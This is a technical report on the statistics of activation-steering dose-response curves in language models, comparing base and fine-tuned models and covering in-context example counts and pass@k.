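Sociologists encountered this problem when comparing logistic regressions for different groups. *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (Allison, 1999) uses the promotion of university biochemists as an example. The coefficient for publications was larger for men than for women. This could mean that publications helped men's chances of promotion more, or that they helped both equally and unmeasured influences on promotion varied more among the women. A logistic coefficient measures an effect relative to the unexplained variation, so when the effect is the same in both groups, the group with more unexplained variation has a smaller coefficient.

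Mood (2010), in *Logistic Regression*, stressed that this happens even when the unmeasured influences are unrelated to the variable under study. Such influences shrink the coefficient in a logistic regression, whereas in a linear regression they add noise without biasing it. Running both models on the same prompts at every dose therefore doesn't solve the problem. It ensures that a prompt's threshold is unrelated to the dose, but the thresholds can still vary more in one model than in the other.

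Allison proposed a test that lets the unexplained variation differ between groups. It needs at least one other predictor that has the same effect in both groups, and a sweep that varies only the dose has no such predictor.

The averaged curves still accurately describe how often each model responds across the tested prompts. If an evaluator wants to know how many prompts will trigger the behaviour at dose 5, the averaged curve is the right one to use. But it is misleading to read its slope as the slope for a typical prompt.

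### How much prompts differ in practice

The best evidence on variation between prompts comes from multiple-choice questions. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) steered two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, on 40 sets of questions. At each of seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5, they measured the log-odds of the answer that showed the target behaviour against the answer that didn't. They then fitted a straight line to these values for each question and used its slope as the question's steerability score.

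The scores varied widely within every behaviour. Some were negative, meaning that steering made the intended answer less likely, and in several sets this happened for almost half the questions. The scores formed one broad cluster in some sets and two in others, such as questions about preferring a small immediate reward. Part of the variation depended on whether the intended answer was labelled A or B, which had nothing to do with the behaviour, although Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels when they built the vectors.

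Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found much the same at a coefficient of 1. About a third of the test questions moved the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across 36 sets. They used the same Llama model and family of questions, so their result is more a confirmation than independent evidence.

These results are a bigger problem for the averaged curve than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes that every prompt has the same slope. If two-thirds of the prompts went from 0% to 100% as the dose rose and the other third went from 100% to 0%, the averaged rate would rise only from 33% to 67%. Prompts that never respond also lower the averaged curve's ceiling. If fine-tuning made those prompts responsive, the ceiling would rise even if the other prompts' curves stayed the same.

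When prompts fall into two clusters with different thresholds, averaging can produce a step in the curve. Suppose half the prompts have a threshold of 2 and half a threshold of 6, all with a slope of 2. The averaged curve rises to about 50%, almost levels off around dose 4, then rises again. Fitting a single logistic curve would smooth over the step and give a shallower slope than either cluster has.

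Some prompts may need stronger steering than others. Braun lists this as one possible reason why steering is unreliable, since a coefficient that is too weak for one prompt may be too strong for another. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) recorded the lowest dose at which each harmless prompt produced a refusal. With most of their vectors, the median dose in one model was 1 for one set of prompts, 3 for another and 5 for a third.

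Stronger steering won't work on every prompt. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorted failed prompts into four types using measurements of the model's activations. In the most common type, which made up 30–90% of failures depending on the family of concepts, the prompt's activations pointed away from the steering direction. In another 10–35% of failures, the activations looked like those of successful prompts, and the intended word ranked second to fifth among the model's predictions. Prompts in the second group may only be below threshold, while those in the first may not have a threshold in the ordinary sense. The method in *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (Becker, Chu and Lao, 2026) sets a separate steering strength for each prompt. It improved the log-odds measure on just over 77% of prompts, but the rest didn't improve even with individually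 set strengths.

Responses also vary between steering vectors. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a study of whether models notice injected concepts, tested 500 concepts in Google's Gemma 3 27B. It divides them at a detection rate of 32%, with 242 concepts at or above that level and 258 below. In one experiment, the average detection rates before any further intervention were 66.1% in the first group and 8.8% in the second. A curve averaged over concepts would hide this difference, as one averaged over prompts hides differences between prompts.

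Multiple-choice results may not carry over to ordinary writing. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) tested whether the position of a prompt's activations along the steering direction predicts whether steering will work on that prompt. The position was predictive for multiple-choice questions, but the relationship did not hold in less controlled settings. An experimenter studying free text therefore can't assume that the spread found in multiple-choice tests applies, or infer each prompt's threshold from its activations. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model also requires knowing whether fine-tuning usually makes the spread larger or smaller, which none of this evidence shows.

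### What greedy decoding hides

Many steering experiments use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word, so each prompt and steering strength gives one fixed output. This ensures that any difference between outputs at different steering strengths comes from the steering alone, as *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) explains.

But greedy decoding makes it impossible to measure how gradually a model's response to a single prompt changes. Suppose the model must choose between "yes" and "no". In one model, steering raises the probability of "yes" on a prompt from 40% to 60%, and in another from 1% to 99%. In both models, greedy decoding outputs "no" before steering and "yes" after it. Repeating the run produces the same outputs, and adding prompts only improves the estimate of where the outputs switch.

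Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and greedy decoding is the limit of sampling as the temperature approaches zero. For a choice between two single-word answers, a temperature of T divides the log-odds by T. This doesn't change the threshold, but it changes the slope from s to s/T, so a temperature of 0.5 doubles the slope. Both models have to run at the same temperature, or the difference in temperature will create a difference in slope.

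Pinto used greedy decoding on about 200 prompts per condition, so the slopes of his fitted curves mainly reflect how spread out the prompts' thresholds were. The agent curve in Llama 3.1 8B looked somewhat steeper than the chat curve, but the prompts' thresholds may simply have been closer together in the agent setting. This problem affects his main claim much less, because that claim is about the direction in which the thresholds moved.

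When the possible answers are fixed in advance, the experimenter can read the model's probabilities for them instead of sampling. Averaging the log-odds over prompts, as Tan and colleagues did for their averaged curves, also avoids the flattening. If every prompt has log-odds of s(x − m), with the same s but its own m, the average is a straight line with slope s, however much the thresholds vary. But a prompt whose log-odds rise from 5 to 8 counts as much as one whose log-odds rise from −1 to 2, although the first rise barely changes the model's answers. Free-text answers rarely come from a short list, so the experimenter usually has to sample them.

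### Separating the slope from the spread

A quick first check is to sample one response per prompt at each dose and count reversals, which are prompts that show the behaviour at dose 3 but not at dose 5. Suppose the averaged rates are about 27% and 73%. If all the prompts share one shallow curve, about 14 of 200 should reverse by chance. If each prompt has a slope of 2 and the thresholds have a spread of 1.5, only about two should. The averaged curves are nearly identical in these two cases, but the number of reversals distinguishes them. The check requires independent sampling at each dose, so it doesn't work with greedy outputs or with runs that reuse the same random seed.

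Sampling each prompt repeatedly gives a more precise answer but requires more responses. With 100 prompts, five doses and ten samples per prompt at each dose, each model has to produce 5,000 responses, compared with 1,000 for a single sample per dose from each of 200 prompts. Using fewer prompts reduces the total but makes it harder to estimate how much thresholds vary between prompts. Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 completions per prompt at each strength, which is enough to trace a rough curve for each prompt. But with only 12 prompts, even if the experimenter knew every threshold exactly, the estimated standard deviation of thresholds across prompts in general would be uncertain by about a fifth.

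With enough samples, the experimenter can draw a separate curve for each prompt. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026), a study of how models interpret language, does something similar by tracking how the preferred interpretation of each item changes with steering strength. Clusters, and prompts that move the wrong way, are easy to see in such plots. Fitting each curve separately is less reliable. For example, if a prompt has a threshold of 4 and a slope of 2, and the experimenter takes five samples at each of doses 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, then about a quarter of the time no more than one dose will give mixed results. The best-fitting slope is then infinite, so an average of the fitted slopes would be meaningless.

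A hierarchical model avoids this by fitting all the prompts together. In its simplest form, the log-odds for each prompt are

s(x − m − u)

where m is the average threshold and u is how far that prompt's threshold lies from the average. The fit estimates s, m and the standard deviation of u separately for the base and fine-tuned models, and lets each prompt's two values of u be correlated. The experimenter can then test whether the thresholds moved, whether their spread changed and whether the slope for a single prompt changed. Prompts with little data borrow information from the rest, which prevents infinite slopes.

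The statistical model requires assumptions about how the prompts vary. It usually assumes a normal distribution, which fits poorly if the prompts form two clusters or if some respond in reverse. Letting the slope vary between prompts helps with reversed responses but takes more data. The model also doesn't help with greedy outputs. If every prompt switches once and stays on, the best-fitting slope is infinite and only the distribution of thresholds is left to compare.

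That distribution is worth reporting in any case. For each prompt, the experimenter records the two neighbouring doses between which the behaviour appears, then plots the fine-tuned model's threshold against the base model's. A uniform threshold shift puts the points on a line parallel to the diagonal. If the points for high-threshold prompts lie further below the diagonal than the rest, fine-tuning has brought the thresholds closer together.

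Some prompts won't switch on within the tested range. When steering features have the same problem, *Look Before You Steer* (2026) records their thresholds as higher than the largest dose tested, which statisticians call right-censoring. Dropping these prompts instead would distort the comparison. If thresholds average 4 with a standard deviation of 1.7, a sweep that stops at dose 6 misses about 12% of prompts, and dropping them lowers the average to 3.6 and the standard deviation to 1.4. If fine-tuning lowered the thresholds enough to bring those prompts into range, the fine-tuned model could appear to have a wider spread just because fewer of its prompts were dropped.

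## Steering experiments on base and post-trained models

*Thinking Leakage* (Liu and Honavar, 2026) provides the most complete steering comparison of base models and their fine-tuned versions. It covers hybrid reasoning models, which can either write out a long chain of reasoning before answering (thinking mode) or answer straight away (direct mode). Developers sometimes train such a model further in direct mode, hoping for answers that are both quick and accurate. The paper tests whether the accuracy gains come from the model reverting to the reasoning it could already do in thinking mode.

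### Steering a model towards its own thinking mode

The three models were Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 4B, both from Alibaba, and MiniCPM4.1 8B. Liu and Honavar trained each in direct mode with three methods. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a problem and learns to favour the ones that score above the group's average. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it imitates reasoning from another source. In on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), it writes its own answers and learns from a frozen copy of itself. The base models here are the original hybrid models, which could already reason at length.

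The steering vector is the base model's average layer-20 activations in thinking mode minus its average layer-20 activations in direct mode, so a dose of 1 equals the full difference between these averages. Base and trained models received the same vector, with doses measured in the same unit. The test used 120 competition maths problems, with 16 sampled answers to each.

Steering the base Qwen3 8B forwards raised its accuracy in direct mode from 17.8% with no steering to 45.1% at dose 2. The best trained version reached 47.2%, and the base model in thinking mode reached 55.7%. Across the three models, the best dose recovered 92–110% of the best trained version's gain. The 110% figure, for MiniCPM, is slightly inflated because the steered model could write up to 63,488 tokens (word fragments) per answer, while the trained version could write only 32,768.

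In the second half of the experiment, Liu and Honavar steered the trained model in the opposite direction. Training had moved its direct-mode activations along the vector, by about 0.65 of the gap in the GRPO version of Qwen3 8B, and they subtracted this drift while the model wrote its answers. If the drift were the only change from training, accuracy would have fallen back to 17.8%. It fell only to 34.9%, which removed 42% of the gain.

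They repeated this for nine checkpoints (saved stages of training) that had become more accurate and had drifted towards thinking mode. The subtraction removed between 42% and 79% of the accuracy gain, with an average of 54.5%. It removed about 50% for GRPO checkpoints and about 60% for SFT checkpoints. The 79% figure, from an OPSD version of Qwen3 8B, is high because that model had gained less accuracy from training. The subtraction lowered its accuracy by 12.1 percentage points and the GRPO version's by 12.3, but the OPSD version had gained only 15.3 points, compared with 29.4 for the GRPO version.

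### How good the controls were

In the best control, Liu and Honavar steered the base models at dose 1 with a reference vector built from the tidy solution that a model writes after it has finished thinking. This vector was longer than the main one, yet accuracy dropped slightly in all three models (from 17.8% to 15.9% in Qwen3 8B), so adding a large vector in a meaningful direction isn't enough to raise accuracy.

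The controls on the trained models are weak because each subtracted only as much as training had moved the model along the control direction. Training had moved the Qwen models very little along the reference vector, so we learn little from finding that subtracting this movement had no effect. Random directions have the same problem. MiniCPM is the exception, since its drift along the reference vector was about half its drift along the main one. Removing the reference drift left accuracy at 45.1%, compared with 43.6% before, while removing the main drift cut accuracy to 30.4%.

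Two MiniCPM checkpoints had got worse in training and drifted away from thinking mode, so subtracting their drift meant adding the vector. Their accuracy rose from 16.2% to 17.9% and from 6.8% to 8.5%. The changes are small, but accuracy would have fallen if the intervention had simply damaged the models.

Subtraction did some damage by making the models repeat themselves more. The increase was largest in the OPSD version of Qwen3 8B, where repetitive responses rose from 4.8% to 28.2%. But 91% of the accuracy loss remained when the analysis kept only responses that ended normally, so repetition explains little of the main result.

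### Did training move the model along an existing curve?

Liu and Honavar compared how much accuracy changed per unit of movement along the vector. Steering the base models forwards raised accuracy by 14.7 points per unit in Qwen3 8B, 13.3 in Qwen3 4B and 21.5 in MiniCPM. Steering the trained models backwards lowered it by fairly similar amounts (16.6, 17.8 and 21.2 points). But steering the base models backwards, below their normal position, lowered it by only 6.4, 6.0 and 10.9 points per unit, roughly half as much.

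They favour the interpretation that accuracy follows a single curve, shallow below the base model's normal position and steep above it, and that training moves the model up this curve without changing it. In this report's terms, that is a pure threshold shift produced by an internal offset.

The shallow lower part is largely expected, since any S-shaped curve flattens near its floor. In percentage points, a backward push of 1 had 43–49% of the effect of a forward push of 1. In log-odds, it had about 65% of the effect in the two Qwen models and 92% in MiniCPM. So part of the difference between backward and forward pushes comes from measuring accuracy in percentage points.

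The unexplained part of the gain is a bigger problem. If training had only moved Qwen3 8B by 0.65 along the base model's curve, the trained model should score what the base model scores at a dose of 0.65, which is about 26%. It scores 47.2%. The published results for this pair are close to two complete curves, although the paper never lays them side by side:

| Dose | Qwen3 8B, base | Qwen3 8B after GRPO |
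|---|---|---|
| −1.3 | – | 21.2% |
| −1 | 11.1% | – |
| −0.65 | – | 34.9% |
| −0.5 | 15.1% | – |
| 0 | 17.8% | 47.2% |
| 0.5 | 23.1% | 54.5% |
| 1 | 33.5% | 55.3% |
| 1.25 | 37.4% | – |
| 1.5 | 43.5% | 53.7% |
| 2 | 45.1% | – |

The base model reaches 23.1% accuracy at a dose of 0.5, and the trained model reaches it at about −1.2, 1.7 units lower. At 33.5%, 37.4% and 43.5%, the distance between the curves is again between 1.7 and 1.8. The same calculation also gives 1.7 to 1.8 at four accuracy levels for the best GRPO version of Qwen3 4B, and about 1.2 at three levels for MiniCPM. These figures are rough because they come from linear interpolation between the tested doses, and because the size of each model's drift has to be inferred from other results in the paper.

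Still, this is about as close to a threshold shift as any published comparison of a base model with its fine-tuned version has come. Over the middle of the curve, GRPO moved the response sideways and hardly changed its steepness. But the drift that the paper offers as an explanation is too small to account for most of the shift. In the Qwen models, the curve shifted by 1.7 units, while the measured drift is only about 0.65.

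One possible explanation for the remaining gain is drift in other directions at the same layer. Liu and Honavar tested this in Qwen3 8B by subtracting the entire average change in activations. Accuracy fell to 32.5%, barely lower than when they subtracted only the part along the vector, and half the gain remained. That half must come from changes that an average at layer 20 can't capture, such as adjustments that differ from problem to problem or changes in how the later layers use their input.

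The larger shift also explains a result that fits the paper's explanation badly. Doubling the subtraction put the model as far below the base model's normal position as training had put it above. The paper's explanation predicts that the second step should produce about half the drop of the first, because it takes place on the shallow part of the curve. Over the nine checkpoints, the average drop was 12.5 points for the first step and 11.0 for the second. Among responses that ended normally, the second drop was about 60% as large as the first, which fits the paper's explanation better, but that filter excludes more responses at the larger subtraction. If the whole curve has moved by 1.7 units, the GRPO version of Qwen3 8B is still on the steep part after both steps.

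A sideways shift doesn't explain the results near the top of the curve. The base model gained only 1.6 points between doses 1.5 and 2, while the trained model reached 54.5% with an extra dose of just 0.5. To match that, the base curve would have to jump by 9 points just beyond dose 2, where it was levelling off. Only 6% of the base model's answers at dose 2 hit the length limit, so even if all of those had been correct, the total would be about 51%. Training may have raised the ceiling of the steering curve. It's also possible that a dose of 2 does some harm, which the trained model avoids because it needs a smaller dose. The base model scored 55.7% in thinking mode, so it was already capable of this accuracy.

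The size of the shift also depends on which behaviour is measured. Liu and Honavar counted words typical of the models' reasoning, such as "wait" and "alternatively". For Qwen3 8B, the same comparison using these counts gives a shift of roughly 1.1 to 1.4 units, less than for accuracy. The trained model reached 47.2% accuracy with answers averaging about 9,300 tokens, while the steered base model reached 45.1% with about 14,600. GRPO seems to have made the model reason more effectively for a given amount of reasoning, as well as reason more.

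Other training methods gave messier curves. For the OPSD version of Qwen3 8B, the distance between the curves shrinks from about 1.1 units at 23% accuracy to about 0.4 at 11%. The narrowing could be a real change in steepness, but 60% of the model's responses were repetitive at the lowest dose.

This design can identify a sideways shift in the middle of the curve and gives a rough idea of slope. It can't determine the ceilings, and the paper reports no confidence intervals for the slopes. All the curves are averages over 120 problems, which could mask a change in the spread of thresholds. The 16 answers per problem at each dose are enough to check this by plotting a rough curve for each problem. The Qwen base models' failures were mostly in the maths rather than the format. The cause is less clear for MiniCPM, because 31.7% of its base model's direct answers were repetitive, compared with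 1.6% after GRPO. A response that never reaches a final answer counts as wrong, so part of MiniCPM's gain came from finishing more of its answers.

### Following the prompt instead of memory

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, studied a different behaviour and also recovered part of a training gain by steering, but well short of all of it. They gave models a passage that contradicted something the models had memorised, then asked about it to see whether the models would answer from the passage. Their main starting model was the instruction-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

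They trained it with nine recipes. Five used GRPO, mostly with rewards for other aspects of question answering, and these hardly changed the behaviour. SFT on conflicting passages raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 55.8% to 62.0%. DPO, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, raised it to 64.6%. On questions like those used in its training, DPO raised the share from 58.6% to 96.4%.

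Gupta and Gupta computed the steering vector by taking the starting model's average activations when it followed the passage and subtracting its average activations when it answered from memory. They then steered the starting model at several doses on 137 questions that it could answer from memory. It followed the passage on 64 questions without steering, 78 at dose 20, 80 at dose 30 and 77 at dose 40. Random vectors of the same size had no such effect. The DPO model followed the passage on 104 questions without steering.

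Steering therefore recovered 16 of the 40 questions that DPO had gained, or 40%. But at dose 30, it changed the model's next-word probabilities by more than the study's limit for side effects. The largest dose that passed every check recovered 14 questions, or 35%, which is only two fewer.

If DPO had only moved the model along the curve in this sweep, strong enough steering should have brought the starting model to the DPO model's 104, but the curve peaked at 80. DPO might have raised the maximum response, or it might have made changes that steering with one vector at one layer can't reproduce. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it varied steering strength only in the starting model, which leaves the DPO model's threshold and slope unknown.

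Gupta and Gupta also subtracted the vector from the trained models, at a dose of 50. The DPO model then followed the passage on 42.5% of questions, compared with 70.1% under a random vector. The SFT model followed it on 26.7%, compared with 67.2%. They conclude that both gains depend on a direction that existed before training. But the starting model's rate was 46.7% on a very similar set of questions, so the SFT model ended up about 20 points below that. Liu and Honavar scaled their subtraction to the drift they had measured in each model. Gupta and Gupta's fixed dose of 50 was a strong intervention without that scaling, and it might have lowered the starting model's rate just as much. It also made the DPO model less likely to commit to either answer, with 41% of responses unclear instead of 27%.

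The direction hardly changed during DPO training. Its cosine with the original stayed at 0.968 or higher, even though the model made about 90% of its improvement in the first fifth of training. A vector from the starting model therefore fits the DPO model well, and a mismatch between directions probably isn't distorting the comparison. The starting model lacked the tendency to trust the passage, but it had no trouble with the format, since it was instruction-tuned and the test used only questions it had answered correctly without the passage.

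Dropping unclear answers from the rate can also change the results substantially. When Gupta and Gupta kept the same set of questions at every dose, one estimated effect went from −4.0 to −16.2 points, and a false bump disappeared from the dose-response curve. Their automatic scorer, which looks for the answer's wording in the response, is only moderately reliable, but the gap between the starting model and the DPO model remained when another language model scored the responses.

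### Assistant behaviour in a raw base model

Both of those studies started with models already trained to follow instructions. *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment on Qwen3 4B Base, which had no such training. The author froze the model's weights and trained steering vectors for every layer on example conversations, using the same kind of objective as SFT. With as few as 1,250 examples, the steered model answered questions, called itself an AI assistant and often ended its turn correctly. With one set of vectors at 1.5 times its trained strength, the model could typically keep up a conversation for six to eight exchanges.

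The author also varied the strength of the vectors:

| Multiple of the trained vectors | What the model did |
|---|---|
| −1 | Still continued conversations, but rarely marked the end of a turn |
| 1 to 1.5 | Behaved like an assistant |
| About 3 | Tended to answer in Spanish |
| Above about 4 | Stopped at once, without writing anything |

A logistic curve can't describe the base model's response to steering, because only a narrow range of doses produces an assistant and stronger doses produce different behaviours. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen3 4B served only as a benchmark for the scores and did not get its own sweep. The experiment shows that some dose makes the base model act like an assistant, but it doesn't identify a threshold or slope for either model.

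This result is also weaker evidence of a hidden ability than it first seems. The vectors in the other studies came from the models' own activations, but these were trained on sample conversations and had between 92,000 and 276,000 adjustable numbers, so some of what the model needed could have come from the examples. The author argues that so few numbers can only select behaviour that the base model has already learned, which is plausible for something as common in modern training text as a chat with an AI assistant. However, the vectors were far smaller than the difference between the base and instruction-tuned models' activations, and the author takes this as a sign that ordinary tuning works by a very different mechanism. If so, the result shows that adding a vector can imitate instruction tuning, but not that tuning itself works that way.

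Much of the base model's failure was a matter of format. Its main weakness was failing to end its turn and going on to write the user's next message. The vectors reduced this problem, but it persisted, especially in long or repetitive conversations. A developer could prevent it by cutting off the output where a new user message begins, but the author chose not to because modelling the conversation format was part of the test. The scores therefore combine helpfulness with the ability to follow the conversation format, and a higher score doesn't show which one improved.

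### When steering barely affects the base model

Other results seem to show the opposite, a direction that exists in the base model but has no effect when used for steering. Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior* (not the Xu of *Why Steering Works*), tested this for explanation by analogy. For each of seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions, Xu computed the difference between the model's activations when the prompt asked for an analogy and when it asked for a technical explanation. Xu then added this vector to the model's activations on prompts that didn't ask for an analogy, at every layer and at doses up to 2.

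Another language model rated the responses from 1 to 5 for the quality of the analogy, fluency and following the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, an average that stays low if any one rating is low. These are the best scores that steering achieved:

| Model family | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, 27B) | 1.36 to 1.88 | 3.52 to 3.90 |
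| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 2.35 | 3.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B, 14B, 32B) | 2.57 to 3.05 | 3.14 to 3.23 |

Xu attributes the pattern to how much instruction data the base models had seen. According to the paper, Google kept such data out of Gemma 2's pretraining, while Alibaba mixed it into Qwen 2.5's. On this view, the analogy direction is present in every base model, and exposure to instructions connects it to the output.

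If the Gemma result is right, a threshold shift can't explain it unless the base models' thresholds lie beyond dose 2. A curve that stays flat at every dose has a missing or very low ceiling. But the scoring makes a flat curve almost inevitable. The Gemma base models scored about 1.2 out of 5 for following instructions, with or without steering. Even with perfect marks for analogy and fluency, their overall score would be only 2.4, so it could hardly register a change in the behaviour. Xu acknowledges this problem and points to the Qwen base models, which can follow instructions, as the best answer to it.

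The Qwen scores are also inconclusive. The instruction-tuned models scored between 2.97 and 3.22 on ordinary prompts without steering, so steering may account for very little of a steered base model's score of 3.05. The relevant measure is how far each model's score rises above its own unsteered level, which a comparison of best scores omits.

Xu also measured how much steering changed the models' next-word probabilities, which doesn't depend on following instructions. The change was 0.086 to 0.100 in the instruction-tuned Gemma models and at most 0.018 in their base versions. The smaller change may mean that the base models are insensitive, but Xu takes a change of only 0.004 in the instruction-tuned Qwen 32B as a sign that the direction is already connected. If a small change can mean either, this measure can't show which explanation is right for the base models.

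A simpler possibility is that the vectors themselves differ. In the Qwen pairs, the base and instruction-tuned vectors were nearly parallel, with cosines of 0.94 to 0.97. In the Gemma pairs, the cosines were 0.37 to 0.66, or angles of roughly 50 to 70 degrees. The Gemma base models may have been steered in a poor direction, since a raw text predictor may not treat "explain this using an analogy" as a request. Steering the base model with the instruction-tuned model's vector would test this. It would also help to replace the instruction with the opening of an explanation for the model to continue, which doesn't require following instructions, and to score only whether an analogy follows.

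In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) trained small add-ons that push a model's answers towards honesty at a setting of +1 and towards dishonesty at −1, then tested them on moral dilemmas. Across seven models from the OLMo 3 family, which is available at several stages of post-training, the effectiveness of this steering correlated with the stage of post-training. Clark presents this as a side observation and leaves a systematic study to later work.

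The correlation is hard to interpret as a change in a response curve. Each model has its own add-on, so a weak effect could mean that the model resists steering or that the add-on's training went badly. Results in the paper typically varied by 5 to 7 points between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. Settings of +1 and −1 give only two doses besides zero, which is too few to distinguish a higher threshold from a lower ceiling. Sweeping several add-ons per model over a wider range, and testing each add-on on models from neighbouring training stages, would show whether the difference is in the models or the add-ons.

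## Varying the number of examples or attempts

Outside researchers often can't steer a model, but they can change the number of worked examples in the prompt, or ask the same question many times and count a success if any answer is right.

### How examples add up

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat each example as evidence about which behaviour the prompt calls for. In Bayesian reasoning, the log-odds of a hypothesis after some evidence are the log-odds beforehand, called the prior, plus the weight of the evidence. Their formula for the log-odds of the target behaviour is

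log-odds = b + γN^(1−α) + am

Here N is the number of examples, b is the prior log-odds and γ is the weight of the evidence. The constant α makes later examples count for less than earlier ones. The last term is the effect of steering, with m as the coefficient.

Without steering, this is a straight line when plotted against N^(1−α), with slope γ and threshold −b/γ. Changing b alone moves the curve sideways, so it is a pure threshold shift on this axis. Changing γ, like changing the input gain described earlier, alters both the slope and the threshold but not the rate at zero examples.

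Suppose b is −4, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, so that the log-odds rise with the square root of N. One fine-tuned model has a prior of −3, and another has the original prior but an evidence weight of 2:

| Examples | Base model | Stronger prior | Doubled evidence weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 5% | 2% |
| 1 | 5% | 12% | 12% |
| 4 | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| 9 | 27% | 50% | 88% |
| 16 | 50% | 73% | 98% |
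| 25 | 73% | 88% | 99.8% |

The two fine-tuned models give identical results at one example, but over the whole sweep they differ in how many fewer examples they need than the base model. The model with the stronger prior reaches 27% with five fewer examples and 73% with nine fewer. The model with the doubled weight needs a quarter as many examples as the base model to reach any given level, so its curve, unlike the other model's, would look like a pure sideways shift on a logarithmic axis.

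Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula with questionnaires that ask a model whether a statement is something it would say. Each statement expressed one of five outlooks, including narcissism and the belief that life has no meaning. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions, each answered as someone with that outlook would answer. The researchers read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly from an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, and averaged them over 100 random prompts at each combination of steering strength and number of examples. The answer matching the outlook was "no" for half the statements, so a general drift towards "yes" would have cancelled out.

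For each outlook, they fitted the four constants to 725 averages, one for each combination of 25 example counts and 29 steering strengths. They then left out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicted the missing curves from the rest. The correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.98 on average for rates and 0.97 for thresholds. Two other models of similar size and a 70-billion-parameter Llama gave similar results, although the correlation for thresholds fell to 0.91 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

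The formula has a single γ for all steering strengths, so it would have fitted badly if steering had greatly changed how much each example counted. The result is therefore reasonable evidence that steering shifts the example curve sideways. The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because most of the curves run from near 0% to near 100% and many S-shaped formulas would follow them closely. The formula also fails under strong steering, when the answers drift towards 50% however many examples the prompt contains. Because the fit uses averages over prompts, γ partly reflects how much the prompts differ.

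All the models in the study were instruction-tuned, so the study doesn't show how fine-tuning affects b or γ. To find out, an experimenter could fit the formula to a base model and its fine-tuned version and test which constant changed. Both fits should share one value of α, because α sets the horizontal axis and the two γs would otherwise be in different units.

### What instruction tuning does to the example curve

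Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, made that kind of comparison with a related formula. In their version, the model is unsure which of several tasks the prompt represents. In the two-task case, the expected answer has probability P⁺ under the target task and P⁻ under the alternative. Each example multiplies the odds of the target task by (P⁺/P⁻)^K, where K measures how efficiently the model learns from examples. After n examples, the log-odds of the target task are therefore

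ln(prior odds) + nK ln(P⁺/P⁻)

The predicted response is the average of P⁺ and P⁻, weighted by how likely each task is. This is the four-parameter logistic curve again, with P⁻ as the floor, P⁺ as the ceiling and K ln(P⁺/P⁻) as the slope. Only the threshold depends on the prior.

Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that training had lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour but had not made it harder to learn from examples. In this report's terms, the threshold rose and the slope stayed the same. If the slope is 0.5 per example, a tenfold cut in the prior, from 1% to 0.1%, raises the threshold by fewer than five examples, from 9.2 to 13.8.

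This is one of the few direct results on the distinction, but it covers only one pair of models, and experiments on small models suggest the result may not hold for heavier training. Arora and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on artificial text from five sources, then fine-tuned them on one source. A little fine-tuning strongly changed the models' prior over the sources but left their knowledge of each source mostly intact. More fine-tuning also changed the estimated probabilities within the sources. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before their prior changed.

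The choice of formula also affects the conclusion. On the artificial text, a version of the Hill formula fitted the complete curves about as well as the Bayesian one, with average errors of 2.7% and 2.8% of the mean response. But a pure shift means something different in each formula. In the Hill formula, it multiplies the number of examples needed by a fixed factor, while in the Bayesian formula it adds a fixed number of examples. The best argument for the Bayesian formula is that it predicted unseen data better. When fitted to the first 5% of each curve, it had an error of 4.9% on the rest, compared with 6.2% for the next best formula.

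Testing models only with and without examples gives much weaker evidence than a sweep over many numbers of examples. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, gave models 20 attempts at each question in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Without examples, the base version of Llama 3 70B solved 90.8% of the questions and the instruction-tuned version solved about 58%. With eight examples, the scores were 95.4% and 91.5%. The instruction-tuned model gained far more from the examples, even in log-odds, but we can't tell from two numbers of examples whether its threshold or its slope was different.

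The two versions also made their attempts differently, with the base model starting from each of its most likely first words in turn and the instruction-tuned model sampling at random. On a set of medical calculations, adding examples lowered a small Llama base model's score from 62.1% to 46.4%, and a curve that only rises cannot describe this drop.

### Attempts as a search budget

Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k. With a success rate of p, all k independent attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which gives the earlier formula:

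pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In the earlier example, raising p from 1% to 4% cut the attempts needed for a 50% chance from 69 to 17. This ratio, 4.06, is the same at every level of pass@k, because (1 − p)^k equals exp(k ln(1 − p)) and p affects only the factor ln(1 − p), which multiplies k.

This sideways shift gives little evidence about what triggers the behaviour, because k only counts attempts at the same prompt. For a single prompt, the whole curve is determined by p, the model's probability of succeeding on one attempt. Getting a useful answer from a high pass@k also requires someone or something that can recognise the correct attempt.

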